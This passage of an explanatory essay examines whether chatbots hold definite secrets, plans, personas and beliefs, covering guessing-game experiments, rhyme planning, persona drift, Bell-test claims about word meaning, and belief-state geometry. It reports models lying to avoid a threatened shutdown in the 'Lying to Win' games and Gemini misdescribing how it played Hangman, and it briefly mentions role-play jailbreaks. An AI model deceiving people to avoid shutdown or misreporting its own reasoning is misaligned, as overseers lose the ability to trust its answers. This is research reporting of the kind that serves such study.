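The possible secrets in Hangman are hard to count, so Kocakir and Ugurdag used Bulls-and-Cows. The host picks a five-digit number that has no repeated digits and doesn't start with zero, which allows 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place (marked +) and how many occur elsewhere in the number (marked −). If the secret is 12345, a guess of 12385 scores +4 and a guess of 45987 scores −2.

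Each answer rules out some numbers, and the rest form the consistent set. In simulated games with an honest host, the median size of this set was 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, about 54 after three and 5 after four. By the fifth guess, a single number was left. A host without a secret can therefore easily contradict itself. A host that gave plausible answers but ignored its earlier ones had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn. A host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

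A host can avoid every contradiction without ever choosing a number. At each turn, it picks a random number from the consistent set, gives the answer that this number would require, and then forgets the number. Let C_t be the consistent set after t answers and |C_t| its size. For given guesses, a host that chose its number at random before the game will give a particular series of answers with probability |C_t| / 27,216, because that is the share of numbers that require those answers. For the host that keeps picking new numbers, the probability is

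(|C_1| / 27,216) × (|C_2| / |C_1|) × … × (|C_t| / |C_{t−1}|) = |C_t| / 27,216

which is the same. For example, a pair of answers that leaves 3,864 numbers and then 186 has a probability of 186 / 27,216, or about 0.7%, with either host. In 300 simulated games with each, both hosts took 5.92 guesses on average to beat.

A player who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether the host has a number in memory. Suppose 50 numbers remain and the player gives each a probability of 1/50. With the committed host, the player is uncertain because they don't know which of the 50 is already in the host's memory. With the other host, 1/50 is the chance that the game will end on a given number, and there is no fact about which number it is until then. The probability is equally good for betting in both cases, just as the two models of a quantum measurement give the same statistics.

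Setting the random seed in advance would not give the second host a number. The seed determines how the host would answer each possible series of guesses, but different guesses could lead it to different numbers. A number the host had committed to would stay the same whatever the player asked. Researchers can test for this by copying the conversation and asking different questions in each copy, as Baldelli and colleagues did.

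Their Hangman results also show that real models differ from this ideal. If 100 words were left, a host that picked one at random each time would reject any particular candidate 99% of the time, and would reject all five in about 95% of runs. GPT-OSS 20B did typically reject every candidate, but GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several different words, which such a host would hardly ever do.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot. At the start of each game, ChatGPT said that it had picked a number. A program chose each guess at random from the numbers consistent with ChatGPT's previous answers, so every guess might have been the secret.

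| Game | Numbers left after each answer | First contradiction | Number named at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | Turn 4 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of 8 answers |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | Turn 5 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | Turn 5 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | Turn 7 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
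| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | Turn 6 | None: it said it had forgotten |

In game 4, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT answered +2, contradicting its earlier answers. The results best fit a host that considers earlier turns about 30% of the time, though five games allow only a rough estimate. The term "superposition" fits these games only loosely, because no possible number was left after the first contradiction.

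Contradictions alone do not prove that ChatGPT had no number, since a person who had one in mind but scored guesses carelessly would also produce them. The main argument that ChatGPT had no number is that it had nowhere to store one, but Kocakir and Ugurdag note that nobody has documented whether voice products keep hidden reasoning between turns. So there was very likely no number to know.

They also propose having a server outside the model draw the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the server publishes a fingerprint calculated from the number and some random data. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but at the end the player can check that it matches the number. This way, the player knows during the game that there is already a definite number to find out.

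### When the model keeps its reasoning

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Google's Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its hidden reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave "GALAXY" as the secret word. When the user asked whether the word had an A, the next summary gave "JUNGLE" and Gemini answered no. When the user asked whether it really had a word, Gemini compared itself to "Schrödinger's Hangman" and wrote that it had been checking each letter against any word that might fit, although the summary for the question about A had mentioned only "JUNGLE".

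The status of the secret word changed several times during the game. Before the model sampled its first reasoning, the word was not yet settled. Once "GALAXY" was in the reasoning, the word was a fact that the user did not know. By the next turn, the model had picked a different word, apparently because the service had deleted the old reasoning. If the service had kept it, the user would have remained uncertain about a settled fact until the end of the game.

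Services have begun to keep more of this text. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI lets developers feed earlier reasoning back to the model, and newer Claude models from Anthropic keep theirs by default. The Hangman scores of 82% to 98% show how much this can help, although the stored reasoning took up about ten times as much space as short private notes. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes the secret in it and then uses it. Baldelli and colleagues also ran a medical version in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. In that version, Qwen3 32B scored 16% even with all its reasoning kept, and 18% with notes updated every turn.

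A written choice also lets researchers catch a false answer. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models write their selected object in a separate field of every reply and kept that field in the conversation history. They then asked about each remaining object in a separate copy of the game. When the instructions said that losing would mean being shut down, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Without a threat, no model denied them all. Because the record contained a choice, one of the denials had to be false. In a game with no record, a model that denies every word has falsely claimed to have a secret, but no denial is false about a particular word. The test counts only games in which a model denies everything, so the zeros without a threat do not show that the models kept to a single object.

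### Words planned but not yet written

Activations can also contain something like a choice before the model has written it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

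To check that these features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues changed them while the model was running. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the added word, often changing the rest of the line to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

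In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found similar planning in 23 smaller models with public weights. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line changed how the second line ended. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

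The change also affected words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line already made that rhyme more likely. In a separate test with questions, pushing the model towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

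These results show how a choice can be partly settled. At the line break, the activations for "rabbit" and "habit" have exact values, which make some endings much more likely than others. If the software samples each word, the last word still depends on later draws. Changing Gemma's activations selected a family of rhymes but not the exact word. Someone who says that the model "has probably chosen 'rabbit'" could mean that the features for "rabbit" are probably active, which is a claim about a settled fact, or that the line will probably end with "rabbit", which is a prediction.

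This kind of planning is compatible with the limits on memory because the model can work out the plan again from the same text. In principle, a Hangman host could plan a word in its opening message and look back at those activations on every later turn. The low scores without private memory suggest that models rarely do this reliably enough to answer questions about the word. The rhyme studies looked at words the model was about to write, which is an easier case than keeping a word secret for a whole game.

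### A superposition of characters

Shanahan and colleagues use the secret object to illustrate a wider claim, that a chatbot does not commit to a single character either. In their view, many characters fit the conversation at any point, and the chatbot maintains a "superposition" of them, meaning a probability distribution over possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They take no position on whether the network represents any of these characters internally. (Interpretability researchers use "superposition" for a separate idea, that a network represents more features than it has units.)

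A character is also harder to define than a five-digit number. If one reply is cheerful and a regenerated one is curt, they could come from two characters or from one character in two moods. People who had read every activation might still disagree about which, so part of the uncertainty may be conceptual.

The claim was mainly about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train them further to behave as a helpful assistant, and Shanahan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how this affected their picture. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some measurements in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the activations over the responses in which the model played it well enough, then looked for the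 directions in which these averages differed most.

The main direction was similar in all three models, with reviewers and consultants near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. Lu and colleagues also measured the default assistant, which is the model without a role to play. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the reviewer and consultant end. On the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. They call the line from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or life story, so the axis affects how a model behaves.

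These results place a trained chatbot's default behaviour near one edge of the range of possible characters, which counts against the idea that it is balanced evenly between all of them. Lu and colleagues think that further training mostly moves a model into a region that already existed, because the main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the trained model.

However, Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis. They drifted away when an emotionally vulnerable user talked about their problems or when the conversation turned to the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This resembles the drifting targets in Luo and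 colleagues' guessing games, where the model also recomputed its choice as the text changed. Limiting how far the activations moved along the axis reduced harmful responses to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with little effect on the models' abilities.

But drift across conversations comes from different inputs producing different activations. The superposition claim requires several characters to be possible at the same moment in the same conversation, which drift doesn't show. An average over 1,200 responses can't show this either, because it gives one position however widely the responses are spread. The regeneration check from 20 Questions would be more informative. If researchers sampled many replies to one fixed conversation and all of them fell near the assistant end, the conversation would already have determined that much of the character. If the replies were widely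 spread, that part of the character would still depend on the random draws.

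## Word meanings put to a test from quantum physics

Shanahan and colleagues use "superposition" to mean an ordinary probability distribution, but other researchers take the comparison with quantum physics further. They argue that an ambiguous word has no definite meaning for a language model until something makes the model interpret it, and that an experiment from quantum physics can show this. If they are right, uncertainty about what a model takes a word to mean lies at least partly in the model, because the word has no definite meaning there before it is interpreted.

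In the theory of Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*), an expression such as "bank" has a quantum state ψ that combines several possible meanings. A reader with particular goals and knowledge acts like a measuring device, and interpreting the expression produces one of the meanings. The probability of meaning i is |⟨e_i|ψ⟩|², the squared overlap between ψ and the state e_i for that meaning. *Phase-Associative Memory* (Vishwakarma and Agostino, 2026) describes meaning as "indeterminate prior to the act of interpretation".

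The formula alone is not evidence for this, because any list of probabilities can be written as a list of squares. The evidence has to come from comparing the answers to several questions.

### The CHSH test

In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on how strongly measurement results can be correlated if they only reveal values that already existed. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt turned it into a practical test in 1969, now known by their initials, CHSH. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice measures either A or A′, Bob measures either B or B′, and each result is +1 or −1. E(A,B) is the average product of their results when they choose A and B. It is 1 if the results always match, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they match half the time. The test combines four such correlations:

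S = E(A,B) − E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) + E(A′,B′)

Suppose that each particle carries its answers to both possible measurements from the start. Call Alice's answers a and a′ and Bob's b and b′. For one pair of particles, the four products combine to

ab − ab′ + a′b + a′b′ = a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′)

If b and b′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. The total is 2 or −2 for every pair, so the average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2.

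Quantum theory predicts higher values for entangled particles. With the best choice of measurements, each correlation has a size of about 0.71 and the sign that increases S, so S reaches 2√2, or about 2.83, the maximum for any quantum system. Experiments have measured values above 2, and three of the physicists who ran them shared the 2022 Nobel Prize.

Sienicki (2026) lists the assumptions behind the limit of 2 in a comment on one of the language-model studies. Let x and y be the two questions and let λ be the complete state, as in Harrigan and Spekkens' criterion. Then

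P(a,b|x,y,λ) = P(a|x,λ) × P(b|y,λ)

P(λ|x,y) = P(λ)

The first line means that, given λ, neither Alice's result nor Bob's depends on the other's question or result. The second means that the choice of questions is unrelated to λ.

The first line allows for chance, because λ only has to fix the probabilities. If Alice and Bob each had a device that tossed a coin for every answer, the results would be open events, but all four correlations, and therefore S, would be 0. Conversely, a value of S above 2 doesn't prove that the results were unsettled. In the de Broglie–Bohm version of quantum theory, the particles' positions and the choice of measurements determine every result, yet S still reaches 2.83 because a measurement on one side can instantly affect the other.

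### Surgeons, bus drivers and an ambiguous bat

In their 2025 test, Agostino and colleagues used personas in place of measurements. Each trial used a sentence with two ambiguous words, in the style of "The bank was settled near the bat". One instance of a language model took the persona of a surgeon (A) and interpreted both words. Another did the same as a bus driver (A′), and two more did so under personas for B and B′. Another model call sorted each interpretation into one of two dictionary meanings, scored as +1 or −1. The researchers chose the models at random from a pool that included versions of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT.

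| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| S | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 1.83 |

Four of the eight runs gave a value above 2, but the largest run, with 200 trials, did not.

In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 32 models, the largest of which had about ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest. They used five pairs of words and varied the temperature and two other settings that limit which tokens can be drawn, with ten trials for each combination. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations (35.6%) and reached a maximum of 4.0. For every model, the most common values of S were close to 2.

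They also measured the spread of each model's S values by the width of the middle half, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.82 across models. This width had a correlation of only −0.10 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, −0.27 with how often models make things up, and 0.26 with how often models object to nonsense. From these correlations, they conclude that S reflects something about interpretation that these benchmarks don't measure.

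Every trial in these language-model tests yields all four answers, which undermines the result. No run of a physics experiment can yield all four, because nobody can measure both A and A′ on the same particle. Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)* includes example code that calls the model once for each of the four personas and computes all four products from those answers. The derivation of the limit therefore applies directly to the recorded answers. For each word, the four answers combine to 2 or −2, so averaging over words and trials cannot take S above 2, no matter what produced the answers.

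The reported values above 2 must therefore come from the calculation, or from averaging the four products over different sets of answers. The 2025 paper describes a plain average of products from one set of answers, which could not produce 2.8. The 2026 paper instead rescales the four products from each trial so that their squares add up to 1, and later multiplies by 4. It does not define the operators that turn the rescaled products into correlations, but if each operator picks out a single rescaled product, the formula squares it.

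Suppose, for example, that A and B agree on both words, while A′ and B′ agree with each other but take "bat" in the other sense. Averaged over the two words, the products for AB, AB′, A′B and A′B′ are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so S is 2. Rescaling turns them into 0.71, 0, 0 and 0.71. Squaring these and multiplying by 4 gives 2, 0, 0 and 2, which raises S to 4, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The study may have reached 4.0 this way, which is also beyond the quantum limit. A model that ignored the personas and always read the words the same way would score exactly 2 by either method, which would explain why the values cluster there.

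The design properly isolates the instances, as Sienicki recommends. Each sees only its own persona and shares no memory with the others, so no answer can depend on another instance's persona. But isolated programs on ordinary computers satisfy the first assumption of Bell's theorem, with the weights, the sentence and any shared details serving as λ. Even if researchers measured each correlation in separate trials with randomly chosen personas, S could exceed 2 only through sampling noise, a leak between the instances or a mistake.

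### A program that scores 4

A high value of S is easy to get when one program sees both questions. Consider a program that follows three rules:

1. Use the random seed to pick +1 or −1 as the first answer.
2. If the questions are A and B′, give the opposite as the second answer.
3. For any other pair of questions, give the same number as the second answer.

The correlation is −1 for A and B′ and 1 for the other three pairs, so S = 1 − (−1) + 1 + 1 = 4. The questions and the seed determine every answer. The program breaks the theorem's first assumption because its answer to B′ depends on whether the other question is A or A′.

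In this program, the dependence does not show up in the averages, since each answer is +1 half the time whatever the other question is. If the first answer were always +1 instead of random, the answer to B′ would be −1 when asked with A and +1 when asked with A′. Physicists call this signalling, meaning that the other question changes how often an answer occurs. A system is contextual, in the technical sense, if no single probability distribution over the answers to all the questions reproduces the results for every pair. The program with the random first answer is contextual without signalling, even though it is deterministic once the seed is known.

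Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues (2015), in *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data*, use the same pattern of probabilities to find out which assumption fails. Each answer is well defined in its own context, but it is a mistake to treat the answer to B′ alongside A and the answer to B′ alongside A′ as the same variable. They add that if there is signalling, the two answers have different probabilities and so can't be the same variable, which leaves no reason to check the inequality.

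*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that resembles this program. ChatGPT and Gemini were asked for a good example of "The Animal Acts". In one version, the animal was a horse or a bear and the sound was growling or whinnying, which gave four possible phrases, such as "The Horse Whinnies". Other versions changed the animals to a tiger or a cat, the sounds to snorting or meowing, or both. In a guided conversation, both chatbots' answers gave S = 4. When the chatbots were asked to make each choice 81 times, ChatGPT's answers gave S = 2.25 with one prompt and 3.09 with another, while Gemini's gave 2.12 and 4. An earlier experiment with 81 people gave S = 2.42.

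Here the model chooses the animal and the sound together, so each choice can depend on the options for the other. In the run that scored 3.09, ChatGPT chose snorting over meowing every time when the animals were a horse and a bear, but only 3.7% of the time when they were a tiger and a cat. Ordinary knowledge about cats would explain this difference. An early version of the study described a value of 4 as stronger entanglement. Sienicki objects to this description because quantum entanglement can't produce that value, and thinks the results show that the answers depend strongly on context.

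Some researchers try to subtract the signalling and see whether any contextuality is left. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, count a set of four questions as contextual only if

S − 2 − Δ > 0

where Δ adds up how much the average answer to each question changes between its two contexts. (S is the largest value obtainable with one or three minus signs.) For ChatGPT's score of 3.09, the changes add up to about 4.50, which gives 1.09 − 4.50 = −3.41, so no contextuality remains. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala reviewed opinion polls, visual illusions and word combinations with human participants and found no evidence of contextuality there either.

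### Apples and strawberries

The largest test reported contextuality even after such corrections. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Their design has three questions instead of four, so it does not measure the CHSH quantity. One example starts with "There is an apple and a strawberry", followed by one of three sentences with a blank for the fruit:

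- The ___ is red and the same one is round.
- The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
- The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

No choice of fruits for "red", "round" and "sweet" satisfies all three sentences, because the first two make the red fruit and the sweet fruit the same and the third makes them different. This contradiction comes from the words "same" and "other", which Lo and colleagues wrote into the sentences. BERT provides only one number per sentence, the probability that the blank is "apple" and not "strawberry".

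If BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 in every sentence, the red fruit is the apple 90% of the time in the first sentence but 10% of the time in the third, where "red" describes "the other one". This difference is signalling, and it disappears only if every probability is exactly 0.5.

Lo and colleagues therefore applied two corrections. For each sentence, let ε be the probability of "apple" minus the probability of "strawberry". The first correction comes from *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (2023). With these sentences, a case counts as contextual under this correction if all three values of ε lie between −1/6 and 1/6, so BERT's probability for "apple" must always be between about 0.42 and 0.58. In practice, the test finds cases where BERT is almost undecided between the two nouns. Of the 51,966,480 cases built from nouns and adjectives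 in the Simple English Wikipedia, 77,118 (0.148%) passed.

The second correction is the one based on Δ. With three questions it becomes

Δ = |ε₁ − ε₂| + |ε₂ − ε₃| + |ε₃ + ε₁|

and a case counts as contextual if Δ is below 2. This time 36,938,948 cases passed, or 71.1%. Suppose BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.995 in all three sentences. Each ε is then 0.99, and Δ is 1.98, just low enough to pass. Lo and colleagues report that most cases lie close to this boundary because BERT tends to choose the same noun every time with high confidence. A case can therefore count as contextual when BERT is almost certain of its answer.

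Contextual cases were more common among nouns with similar meanings. Among the most similar 1% of noun pairs, the shares rose to 0.50% and 81.83%. Lo and colleagues attribute this to BERT's similar weights for similar nouns, which tend to make their logits closer and their probabilities more even.

Vishwakarma and Agostino cite the 77,000 cases as evidence of contextuality in BERT's internal representations. But the contradiction would remain if a coin, rather than BERT, filled in the blank, and a fair coin would pass both corrections in every case. BERT's weights and the sentence also determine each probability exactly, and the study involved no random draws. Lo and colleagues are mostly interested in whether quantum methods could help with language tasks.

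### Meaning instead of hardware

The best reply to these objections is that they are about computers rather than meaning, which is the theory's subject. Agostino and colleagues write that applying quantum mathematics to language "does not require that these systems operate by quantum mechanical processes". Aerts and colleagues similarly distinguish physical location from semantic context. They claim only that words in combination behave differently from words on their own, not that a chatbot sends signals faster than light. On this view, each reader's context helps to create the meaning of "bank" in an ambiguous sentence, and there is no hidden meaning for the surgeon and the bus driver to discover.

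Much of this is plausible. Someone who knows every letter of "The bank was settled near the bat" still can't tell which kind of bank it means, because the sentence doesn't specify. A model that has not yet processed the sentence has no interpretation of it, just as the Hangman host without private memory had no secret word. But neither point depends on S being above 2 or implies that anything is unsettled inside a network once it has a prompt.

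Agostino and colleagues want to establish something stronger, using a distinction by Bruza and colleagues between context-sensitivity, in which the context influences an answer through ordinary causes, and true contextuality, in which the property is indeterminate until someone measures it. A language model's persona is part of its input, and researchers can trace its influence through the activations step by step, so the persona's effect is context-sensitivity. Keeping the instances apart removes the influence of the other question, but then S can't genuinely exceed 2. If one model sees both questions, S can exceed 2, but an ordinary influence can explain that. So no test of this kind on an ordinary computer can demonstrate true contextuality.

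The same problem affects their argument against interpretability. They say no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states could reproduce the correlations they measured, so methods that look for such meanings must fall short. But the theorem only rules out answers fixed before the context is known. A network calculates its activations from the whole prompt, so the activations for "bat" can differ between the surgeon's prompt and the bus driver's. Researchers could give each pattern of activations a single fixed meaning, and the model's answers would still vary with the persona.

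Vishwakarma and Agostino compare ordinary language models to classical simulations of a quantum system. This counts against the claim that a network's state is unsettled, because a simulation on an ordinary computer has a definite number in every memory cell at every step, even if properties of the simulated system have no definite values. They also built a language model that calculates with complex numbers, as quantum theory does, which the software stores as pairs of real numbers. At five sizes of up to 100 million parameters, it predicted text less well than a matched model that used real numbers, though it improved faster as it grew. Quantum mathematics could therefore be useful for building language models even if every activation in them has a definite value.

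## A network that represents its own uncertainty

A forecaster's slip of paper is a definite object with a probability written on it, and a network's activations can carry a probability in the same way. The clearest case comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues, who introduced the idea in this form in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on letters generated by a process whose internal states were hidden from the network. They then recovered from its activations the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states.

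### Updating on each letter

A hidden Markov process works like a machine that is in one of several hidden states. At each step, it prints a letter and either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Someone who knows how the machine works but sees only the letters can't be sure which state it is in. The best they can do is give each state a probability and revise the probabilities after every letter. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. The term is technical and doesn't imply that a network has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

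If η is the belief state before the letter x appears, the belief state afterwards is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i moves to state j and prints x. Multiplying η by the table gives, for each state, the probability that the machine has printed x and is now in that state. Multiplying the result by **1**, a column of ones, adds these probabilities up, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence.

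Suppose a machine has two states, and at each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then prints A with probability 0.8 if it is in state 1 and 0.2 if it is in state 2, and otherwise prints B. The rows of T⁽ᴬ⁾ are (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18), and the rows of T⁽ᴮ⁾ are (0.18, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.72). An observer who starts at (0.5, 0.5) and sees an A and then a B makes these two updates:

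| Letter | State 1 | State 2 | Sum | New belief state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.400 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.100 | 0.500 | (0.800, 0.200) |
| B | 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.148 | 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.208 | 0.356 | (0.416, 0.584) |

The observer has seen each letter once but now leans towards state 2, because the machine may have switched since it printed the A.

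### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three letters. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state prints its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who starts out considering the three states equally likely and then sees an A therefore assigns them probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075.

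A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to 1, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards that letter's corner. The next letter makes copies of the copies. After many letters, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

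The network had four layers and 64 activations at each position, and it learned only to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues ran every possible sequence through it and calculated the ideal observer's belief state b for each one. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, where a is the list of 64 activations. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to missing the right point by roughly 0.02.

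A regression with this many adjustable weights might produce a fractal from almost any data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map to a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, 1,000 times over, and the error stayed about the same. They also shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the fractal but broke its link to the activations. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training, and the fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved. A later benchmark, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), also compares trained networks with an untrained one, which is useful because even random weights pass on some information about the input.

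### More than the next letter

The network has to calculate probabilities for the next letter anyway, and in Mess3 different belief states give different probabilities. The regression could therefore have found only the network's predictions. To rule this out, researchers need a process in which different belief states lead to the same prediction.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who has just seen 01 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has just seen 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit, in which case another 0 follows, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 follows. Both observers give 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, the first because the next digit is random and the second because they don't know where the machine is in its cycle. Their belief states therefore differ,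 even though their probabilities for the next digit are the same.

Shai and colleagues trained a network on a machine that prints two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this machine can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. The researchers used regression to find the belief states in the network's activations and measured how far apart they were. The true distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while the distances between the next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. So the network kept distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next digit but help it predict later ones. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the regression had to use the activations of all the layers together.

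A failed regression would not have shown that the information was missing. Shai and colleagues mention another transformer, with hand-chosen weights, that predicts this process perfectly even though no linear map recovers its belief states.

### Being uncertain about the network's uncertainty

Suppose the two-state machine has just printed its first A, and a network's activations encode a probability of 0.8 that the machine is in state 1. One researcher, who fitted a regression to a few hundred sequences, estimates the encoded probability as 0.77. A colleague with more data estimates it as 0.81. The activations are exact numbers that encode a distribution over the machine's states. The difference between 0.77 and 0.81 is a disagreement between the researchers about what the network encodes.

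Different information would remove each uncertainty. Opening the machine would show which state it is in, but would leave the network's 0.8 and both readings unchanged. Another letter would change the network's probability. More sequences would bring the two readings closer together without affecting the 0.8. A researcher can be almost certain that a network is undecided, or very unsure whether it is.

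The states that the distribution covers depend partly on how researchers describe the process. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same letters with the same probabilities. For example, someone could split state 1 into two identical twins, and a different linear map would then give 0.4 for each twin from the same activations. They answer that every process has one standard description, based on the probabilities of all its possible futures, which corresponds to the smallest set of hidden states. Using this description removes the twins, but researchers still choose it, and the network was never shown any of the states.

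### How neuroscientists separate the two

Neuroscientists who look for uncertainty in the brain face a similar problem. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty as a property of an observer's beliefs about the world. For example, the stripes in a blurred image, I, have one definite tilt, s, but the image leaves several tilts possible, with probabilities p(s|I). The viewer's brain has to infer the tilt from the response of its neurons, r, and p(s|r) is usually more spread out than p(s|I) because neurons fire partly at random.

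An experimenter who decodes the tilt from a brain scan also gets a distribution, but its width might only reflect a poor scan. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Geurts and colleagues that addresses this. Participants judged the tilt of faint stripes and reported how uncertain they were. The experimenters modelled how activity in the visual cortex depends on tilt, then used the model in reverse to infer a distribution over tilts for each trial. Participants reported more uncertainty on trials where this distribution was wider. Scanner noise alone would not explain this relationship, since the participants' reports do not depend on the scanner.

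Both could still follow from some feature of the image, such as its contrast. Walker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the image fixed and checking whether the decoded uncertainty still goes with behaviour, as it did in a study of monkeys. This is one of several criteria they apply to such claims:

- **Sensitivity:** the activity changes when the uncertainty changes.
- **Specificity:** it does so even when related features, such as contrast, stay the same.
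- **Invariance:** it does not change with features that have nothing to do with the uncertainty.
- **Functionality:** it affects behaviour.

By these standards, the Mess3 regression shows sensitivity, and the comparison with next-digit predictions tests specificity. Shai and colleagues had not tested functionality, that is, whether the network uses its belief states to update. The monkey experiment has no direct equivalent here because it relied on the same image producing different neural responses on different trials. A network produces the same activations every time it gets the same input, so researchers have to change the activations themselves and see what happens.

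### Changing the belief state

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, altered the activations of Shai and colleagues' own Mess3 network so that the regression's reading moved to each of 496 belief states spread over the triangle. They then compared the network's next-letter probabilities with those of an ideal observer in the same belief state. They ran this test with three sets of directions in activation space. One came from plain regression, as in the original study, another from regression with a penalty on large weights, and the third from a method that ignores decoding and searches directly for changes with the right effect on the output.

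| How they found the directions | Error in reading the belief state | Error in the output after the change | Angle to the directions from the direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Plain regression gave by far the most accurate readings, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The penalised regression was about 40 times less accurate, but changes along its directions moved the output mostly as Bayes' rule requires.

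Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that regression gives to each independent direction in the activations:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

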